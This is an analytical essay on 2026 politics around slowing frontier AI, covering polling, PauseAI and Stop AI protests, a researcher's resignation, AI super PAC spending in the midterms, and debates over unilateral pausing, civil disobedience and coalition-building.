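The low support for a ban in the last row doesn't mean that people want superintelligence, since someone who hears "outright ban" may think of losing tools they use every day. In a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, 58 per cent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also reports that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI. Bryson Gillette also ran the 2025 poll but asked a different question, so comparing the two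 doesn't show a trend.

Competition with China has a similar effect. In the Reuters/Ipsos sample, 73 per cent thought it more important for America to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China. Most also wanted to slow development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. People can hold all of these views if they imagine a slower race that America still wins, but a politician who has to choose between speeding up and slowing down can cite a majority for either.

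Republican support for a pause is also less secure than the 63 per cent support for the Sanders–Casar bill suggests. In Politico's poll, 44 per cent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 chose the pause and 40 per cent chose to continue. If about 700 of the Americans in the sample voted for him, the margin of error on each figure is nearly four points, so either option could be ahead. Almost half of Trump's voters also said America shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping up means taking risks.

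Fear of extinction is harder to interpret. In each of the six countries, 55 to 65 per cent of people said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12 per cent agreed that it almost certainly would. It is hard to believe that one adult in eight really expects this and still plans for the long term, so some of them may have been expressing dislike of AI.

### How much voters care

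People can easily tell a pollster that a threat concerns them without ranking it among the most serious. In December 2025, 75 per cent of Britons told YouGov they were concerned AI could threaten humanity. But when other researchers asked British adults to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any, only about 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear weapons.

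American polls have the same problem. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40 per cent of registered voters called AI regulation "extremely" urgent for the federal government and 37 per cent called it "very" urgent. The same voters may consider hospitals, rents and petrol prices just as urgent. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted just before the November elections that voters didn't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

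Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 per cent of voters in November exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But the question combined the two, so the result doesn't separate voters worried about a threat to humanity from those worried about their electricity bills. Voters could also call any number of other issues major factors. Still, the result makes it difficult to maintain that voters don't care.

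Until the election, people who did care about AI had no obvious party to support on the issue. Pointer reports that 23 per cent of Americans trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Pollsters could better measure how strongly people feel by asking them to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differ on AI, taxes, abortion and health care. With enough pairs, researchers could estimate how many votes a position on AI gains or loses, which a legislator needs to know before sponsoring a pause.

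### Marches, sign-ups and a resignation

The 2026 protests were small compared with these majorities. About 300 people joined PauseAI's February march in London, which went from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. Yeni Şafak reports that the marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. Hundreds joined PauseAI UK's march in late November, where one protester wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems until people can do it safely, and another wanted international regulation.

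Far more people heard about a single resignation. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic on 8 September and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams, he said many of his colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right.

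*Noahpinion* has no firm explanation for why Coxon's warning spread so widely. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google with similar fears in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, and other researchers had followed with far less attention. *Noahpinion* suggests that people may have been readier to listen because of the Hugging Face attack, AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem, or simply how much more capable AI had become. If the attack did prepare them, it makes little sense to ask whether the attack or Coxon's warning changed people's minds, because neither would have done so alone.

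PauseAI's weekly number of new volunteers doubled to about 100 after the July attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. These numbers come from a press report republished by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine sports website, and their source is presumably PauseAI. The doubling fits PauseAI's separate claim that it used to get about 200 applications a month, or just under 50 a week. The report doesn't give a figure for how many of the 681 went on to do anything.

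The order of events suggests that protests were much more a response to incidents and insiders than a cause of the companies' actions. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* recounts that Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, helped to organise an emergency demonstration because of Coxon. Dario Amodei called for pacing four days after Coxon resigned, but neither of the reasons he gave concerned marches.

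Protest may still have contributed to the surge. PauseAI held demonstrations in London, Paris and Berlin the same week that Coxon resigned, and some of the 681 may have joined because of them. Frightened people also had an organization to join only because volunteers had spent three years building it. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said that handing out leaflets outside a London Underground station had never been so easy, because someone came up to talk every few minutes. Many of these people were worried about schools and sloppy office work, and those who brought up "killing everyone" were mainly young.

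Coxon's resignation didn't cause everything that followed it, either. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill the week before he resigned, although *Noahpinion* lists it among politicians' reactions to his resignation. Data for Progress published its poll on the bill the day after he resigned, so it must have done most of its interviews before anyone outside the industry had heard of him. Coxon seems to have had much more effect on how many people acted on their worries than on how many people were worried.

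Local campaigns against data centres have grown too. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland says its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000. Local campaigners can win without persuading a president or a foreign government, since a council can refuse planning permission. But the company can then train the same model somewhere else.

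### What studies of other movements found

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because large crowds gather where people already agree with the cause. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and rain kept some people at home whatever their politics. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared counties where it rained that day with dry counties that had a similar chance of rain at that time of year.

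The dry counties had bigger rallies, and they later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Each extra protester brought in an estimated 7 to 14 Republican votes, so the rallies must have influenced many people who weren't there. Members of Congress whose districts had larger rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards.

This is good evidence that protest can change policy, but the study's numbers can't be applied directly to AI protests. If the 300 people in London had been as effective as the Tea Party's protesters, they would have moved between 2,100 and 4,200 votes in a country where nearly 29 million people voted in 2024. The Tea Party met in hundreds of places on the same day, and it had an opposition party ready to take its votes. AI campaigners have had nothing on that scale. The study also compared the effects of bigger and smaller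 rallies at the start of a movement, so it doesn't show what one more march adds after three years.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested Holly Elmore's idea that radical activists help moderate ones. Their paper, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the tactics and demands of a more radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less extreme, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands did not have this effect.

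If that holds for AI, a group that demands a permanent ban could make a pause look moderate only through its tactics, not just by asking for more. But participants in the experiments knew exactly which group had done what. When someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, people reading the news had no such description, and many may not know that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organisations. The experiments also measured attitudes straight after reading. A politician voting months later may have forgotten which group did what and associate petrol bombs with everyone who worries about AI.

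### The money on both sides

Americans can give unlimited money to super PACs, which can spend any amount on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026, and both got much of their money from people in the industry. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules, while Public First wants stricter oversight. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives most of the figures below.

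| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48 looks better than it is, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's record unless it refers mainly to competitive races. The network's most expensive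 loss was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on her race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Trump had won the state by 18 points.

Both sides cared most about a Democratic primary in June, in which Leading the Future set out to make an example of Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries altogether, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. He lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much trying to save him as Leading the Future spent against him. Money therefore can't be the whole explanation, although people often take his loss as proof of what industry money can do to a legislator.

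Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election's contested races, and those races received only 5 per cent of the super PACs' direct spending. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash. Leading the Future's explanation, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, is that it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. Both explanations could be true, but Leading the Future still had $34 million shortly before the election, which suggests some reluctance to spend it.

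Some of the resistance came from inside the industry. After the attack on Bores, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. The withdrawn sum was almost half of what the network spent in the whole campaign, and more than 40 times what PauseAI has spent since 2023.

Leading the Future's donors can't count on the politicians they helped. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI laws that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails".

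Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to data centres helped decide key races. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on the subject and beat Republican incumbents. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, including where AI wasn't much of an issue. Nobody has yet separated the effect of AI from these other factors. Politicians' beliefs about that effect may matter more than its actual size. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be more afraid of voters on this issue than of industry money.

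### What Congress and the White House have done

After the election, Sanders said the new Democratic majority must pass the pause and the ban in his bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, along with a moratorium on data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari said action "can't wait until 2027", Common Dreams reports.

The bill was still in committee at the start of December and will probably lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it. The new majority will make hearings much easier to arrange, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they will have to "plant new forests". Subpoenas can force companies to reveal what they know about the risks, but not to stop training models.

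The White House is the larger obstacle. President Trump still opposes a slowdown. In late September he chose a voluntary accord over new laws and said he wanted AI companies to "self-police". In the Associated Press poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, but he can block a law without majority public support. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Supporters of a slowdown would have to persuade many Republicans, whose own voters are divided over a pause and worried about falling behind.

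## Disagreements among opponents over demands and tactics

No American law limiting frontier training is likely soon, so opponents of the race have to decide what to demand of companies and their employees in the meantime. They have argued over demands for years. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate, describes participants who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible, and whether it would help. By autumn 2026 the sharpest argument was about whether a company should stop when its rivals won't. Opponents also disagree about whether to break the law and whom to campaign with.

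### Whether anyone should stop alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander coined the acronym for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He uses it for three demands on people he calls "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take the danger of misaligned AI seriously:

1. Companies run by such people must stop building advanced AI, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
2. Employees who share the worry should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.
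3. Countries that share it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

Alexander complains that SURA has no plan in case the race continues anyway. PauseAI doesn't make SURA its main demand because it wants an international agreement.

Alexander also wants a global pause. He calls any attempt to get one Plan A and everything else Plan C. He takes the labels from AI 2040, which Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes as a positive vision by the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander's Plan A is broader than theirs and includes several of their plans.

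In his preferred version of Plan C, the more careful companies first build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and concentrate on alignment. They release their aligned AI just before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander thinks SURA would damage this plan because only people who care about safety would obey it. If a careful company stopped, a careless one would take the lead, and if careful employees quit, their colleagues would build the same system without them. He considers a global pause the best outcome but unlikely, so he expects many of the futures in which humanity survives to depend on Plan C. He supports working for Plan A while preparing for Plan C.

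Zvi replied in early November 2026. He agrees that a global pause may well not happen, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that Plan C would suffer if every careful person followed SURA. But he doubts that one more resignation or public warning does any harm, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans. He says the world should prepare for both, but this doesn't mean each person or group must, so someone who is good at campaigning can leave Plan C to others.

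They also disagree about how likely Plan C is to work. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks Plan C could work by using a series of stopgaps to keep AI aligned until it can do the alignment research itself. But he thinks the chance of doom could exceed 90 per cent if the approach is unsound, if the labs carry it out badly, or if they succeed and then have no good plan for what to do with aligned superintelligence.

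In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi reports from an AI conference that some people give this approach only about a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, while others think it is probably suicidal.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a global pause, and humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if it happens. A campaign for SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15 per cent. It also drives so many careful people out of the labs that humanity's chance of surviving without a pause falls by a tenth, for example from 50 per cent to 45. The last column shows what happens if the campaign instead raises the chance of a pause to 30 per cent.

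| Chance of surviving without a pause, before any campaign | Overall survival, no campaign | Overall survival, campaign raises chance of pause to 15% | Overall survival, campaign raises chance of pause to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.0% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 21.9% | 34.8% |

Alexander's overall estimate puts him close to the top row, where the campaign does harm even if it triples the chance of a pause. Someone in the bottom row should support it in either case. The two could agree about politics and the damage to the labs and still disagree about SURA because one is more hopeful about alignment.

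In general, the campaign improves humanity's chances if:

rise in chance of a pause × (survival with a pause − survival without one) > remaining chance of no pause × fall in survival without one

If the chance of a pause rises to 15 per cent, a person in the top row should support the campaign only if it lowers the chance of survival without a pause by less than about 1.2 percentage points. For a person in the bottom row, the limit is 5 points, half the chance they started with.

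Neither man would accept all the assumptions. Alexander thinks SURA makes even a global pause less likely, so the campaign would do harm in every row. Zvi thinks moderate versions also help Plan C, which would make the campaign beneficial in every row. It would therefore be useful to know what effects resignations have.

### What happens when people quit

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best evidence that quitting can help. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-author, had struggled for years to get lawmakers' attention. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Soares's account of a Washington meeting planned with one representative. About six members of Congress came through, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous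 year, though AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

Earlier resignations had attracted far less notice, so the next person to quit can't count on the same effect. Employees may still have to quit to speak freely. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, interviewed people from the labs about extinction, and most of those who talked had already left. Zvi says current employees face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes need permission to speak.

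How much harm a resignation does depends on the job. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Google lost no safety research when he left. Under Plan C, his departure could still do harm, but only if Google is one of the careful companies and his work would have helped it keep a lead. An alignment researcher who leaves takes away the skill that Plan C needs. It seems reasonable to encourage O'Callahan's choice without telling the alignment researcher to follow him, but Alexander's definition of SURA treats the two alike.

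Irving thinks the whole argument is aimed at a strawman. He favours a conditional pause, which ends if other labs don't follow. During the pause, the company moves its staff to alignment and products instead of losing them. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and tightens that definition later with other companies' help. This avoids most of the damage Alexander fears. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for two months resumes with about four months of lead and its careful employees still there.

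### Whether careful people may build it

Some opponents would reject Plan C even if its expected results were better. Deontologists judge an act by whether it breaks a moral rule, not only by its results. Zvi isn't a deontologist, but he says that building something that might kill everyone looks "rather deontologically evil", and he rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He was also appalled by Alexander's comparison between working on frontier AI and using it, since one customer's subscription makes almost no difference to development.

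Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes a different moral objection. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he says he partly learned from Alexander's essays. He argues that Plan C fails this test because any group can decide that AI is dangerous, that the group itself is the most trustworthy, and that it must therefore build AI first. He compares Plan C to the openly domineering views of some American technologists. He says Alexander's tone is much kinder, but under both plans the good side should accelerate. Buterin has only medium confidence in this, and thinks anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

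Alexander answered that a mutual pause is his first choice and a pause among careful companies his second. He objects only to telling the better side to surrender if both fail. By analogy, he thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and doesn't want their candidates to drop out mid-race.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and some citizens build a militia to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too.

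Alexander's comparisons leave out the danger of winning. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't risk killing everyone on Earth, but he estimates that even a really good Plan C might carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Pace's comparison includes that danger but assumes the government has already dealt with the cartels when it decides what to do about the militia. It therefore doesn't address Alexander's question of what to do when nobody can stop the worse side. If governments can enforce a mutual pause, both companies should have to stop, and Alexander would agree.

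Much of this disagreement depends on whether a global pause is achievable. *plan a by ai 2040*, a LessWrong discussion of the Plan A proposal, compares it to attempts to control nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. It finds the arguments against an AI deal no stronger than the arguments against a nuclear deal were then, and says the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, "wasn't hopelessly far from working". But the Baruch Plan failed, and a nuclear arms race followed. The comparison therefore supports both taking Plan A seriously and preparing a fallback.

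### Lawful protest and civil disobedience

PauseAI keeps its protests within the law. In *Explaining the Joke*, one of its members says the group wants to be open to everyone, including people who are reasonably reluctant to join a movement that encourages lawbreaking. Pull the Plug, a British group, organised the February 2026 march in London jointly with PauseAI, so that march had to stay within the law too. Stop AI deliberately breaks the law with its blockades but commits its members to nonviolence.

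Roger Hallam, a founder of the British climate group Extinction Rebellion, makes the best-known argument for disruption. When people say they support a cause but can't stand the protesters' methods, he counts them as supporters, because he only wants their approval of the cause. In his view, a disruptive protest is meant for the few people who admire it and might join. He also argues that the group keeps growing if the authorities ignore it and gains sympathy if they overreact.

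A reader of *Explaining the Joke* replied that the approval may have existed before the protest, and that the protest may have reduced it. They cited an experiment in which average support for a movement was 3.07 when its tactics were moderate and 2.60 when they were extreme. The PauseAI member answered that people can dislike a movement and still support its cause, and that some might be more eager to join it. But they admitted that another part of the research, on protests against Donald Trump, found some damage to the cause.

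This doesn't contradict the experiments in which a radical group's tactics made moderates more popular, since disruption can reduce support for one group while increasing it for another. But Hallam's argument seems to fit AI less well than it fits climate change, because he designed his model for a public that already agrees and a government that won't listen. Many people are still deciding what they think about AI.

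Both PauseAI and Stop AI have reason to worry about people who use more extreme tactics than they do. In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Members feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. The group expelled him and warned the police. Both groups' rules would forbid attacks like the petrol bombing of Sam Altman's house.

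Zvi, who has worried about extinction for longer than most campaigners, calls political violence "Completely and Always Unacceptable" in *AI #163*. Some critics of the movement mistakenly cite Yudkowsky's call for military enforcement of a ban as an endorsement of such violence. Governments openly enforcing a treaty is very different from one person deciding whom to hurt. Violence also wouldn't work, because a company can replace an executive and an attack gives politicians a reason to stop meeting campaigners.

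### Whether small protests do harm

A group can also look extreme without breaking any law. If 20 people stand outside an office with signs about human extinction, passers-by may conclude that hardly anyone else is worried. *Explaining the Joke* lists related fears that early campaigns will seem alarmist or use up political goodwill that campaigners need later. Some people would rather wait for a "warning shot", an AI failure serious enough to change public opinion.

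The PauseAI member replies that people's reaction to a warning shot depends on what they have heard beforehand. Greg Casar's story supports this. He became worried about extinction after reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book, so he was already prepared to act when the Hugging Face attack happened and Coxon resigned. But a book persuaded him, and his example doesn't show that a march of 20 people would have done the same.

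The same 20 people could make a much stronger impression by writing letters. The PauseAI member estimates from personal interviews that 5 to 10 personal letters can significantly change a representative's position on a new issue. Twenty letters would be twice the upper estimate, and they would not reveal how small the group was. Small groups would probably do better to write letters and request meetings, and to march only when many people will come. A small protest is useful mainly for training organisers and giving new members something to do together, and the PauseAI member values it for both.

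### Whether to join people who want different laws

Many more people dislike AI than fear that it will kill everyone. When a PauseAI member handed out flyers, between a quarter and half of the people who stopped to talk were open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Most of the rest didn't argue but focused more on unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. Campaigners can reach these people by talking about what already worries them.

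Some opponents of the race are uneasy about the public's reasons for disliking AI. Zvi says in *AI #156 Part 2* that people hate AI "mostly for the wrong reasons", and *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* says almost the same. Their practical worry is that a company could win over a data centre's neighbours by paying their electricity bills and then train its next model there. The criticism still sounds condescending, since losing a job to AI is a good reason to dislike it.

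Katja Grace thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous. She thinks the wrong regulations will often just slow AI down by accident, which she would welcome, and that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little.

Her argument can be tested on an invented bill. Suppose a union, an artists' association and a privacy group ask PauseAI to support a law that would:

- make AI companies pay artists for the work they train on;
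- require employers to give a year's notice before replacing workers with AI;
- ban live facial recognition in public places.

The bill would please most of the coalition but leave companies free to train models of any size. The payments might slow them a little. If the payments came to 4 per cent of a company's spending on computing, and the company cut its largest training run by the same percentage, its next model would be about 11 days late, assuming that effective computing power for such runs quadruples each year. A well-funded company would probably raise the money instead and lose no time. The accidental slowing that Grace describes does sometimes happen, but this bill would cause almost none.

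PauseAI might still gain allies. Suppose the joint campaign has 10,000 active supporters, half of whom joined because of jobs, art or privacy. If that half leaves once the bill passes, 5,000 people remain to demand limits on frontier training. If the other 5,000 would never have joined PauseAI anyway, it has lost only the months its volunteers spent on the bill. If even 1,000 of them stay, those months may have been worthwhile.

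PauseAI could also ask its partners for something in return, such as support for a clause requiring companies to report their largest training runs to the government. Artists and unions would give up nothing by agreeing. The clause wouldn't limit training, but a government needs that information to enforce any later limit. If the partners refused even this, PauseAI would learn that they were unlikely to support a pause.

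Some of the coalition's aims would conflict with PauseAI's. A health workers' union might want to ban AI that reads scans. PauseAI's demand doesn't cover such tools, and a ban would lead to patients' deaths without making superintelligence less likely. It would also strengthen the accelerationists' argument that slowing AI kills people. Privacy groups may be wary of a pause because governments would have to monitor computing, especially if inspectors had to look beyond large data centres.

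Campaigners also have to be honest with each other about their aims. An artist who marches behind a banner about jobs should know if the organisers mainly want to stop superintelligence and might accept a law that does nothing for artists. Some critics of AI think talk of extinction is advertising for the companies, and they would feel used if they learned of the organisers' main aim only later. PauseAI and Pull the Plug could march together in London without hiding this disagreement, but to draft a joint bill they would have to decide whose demands to drop first.
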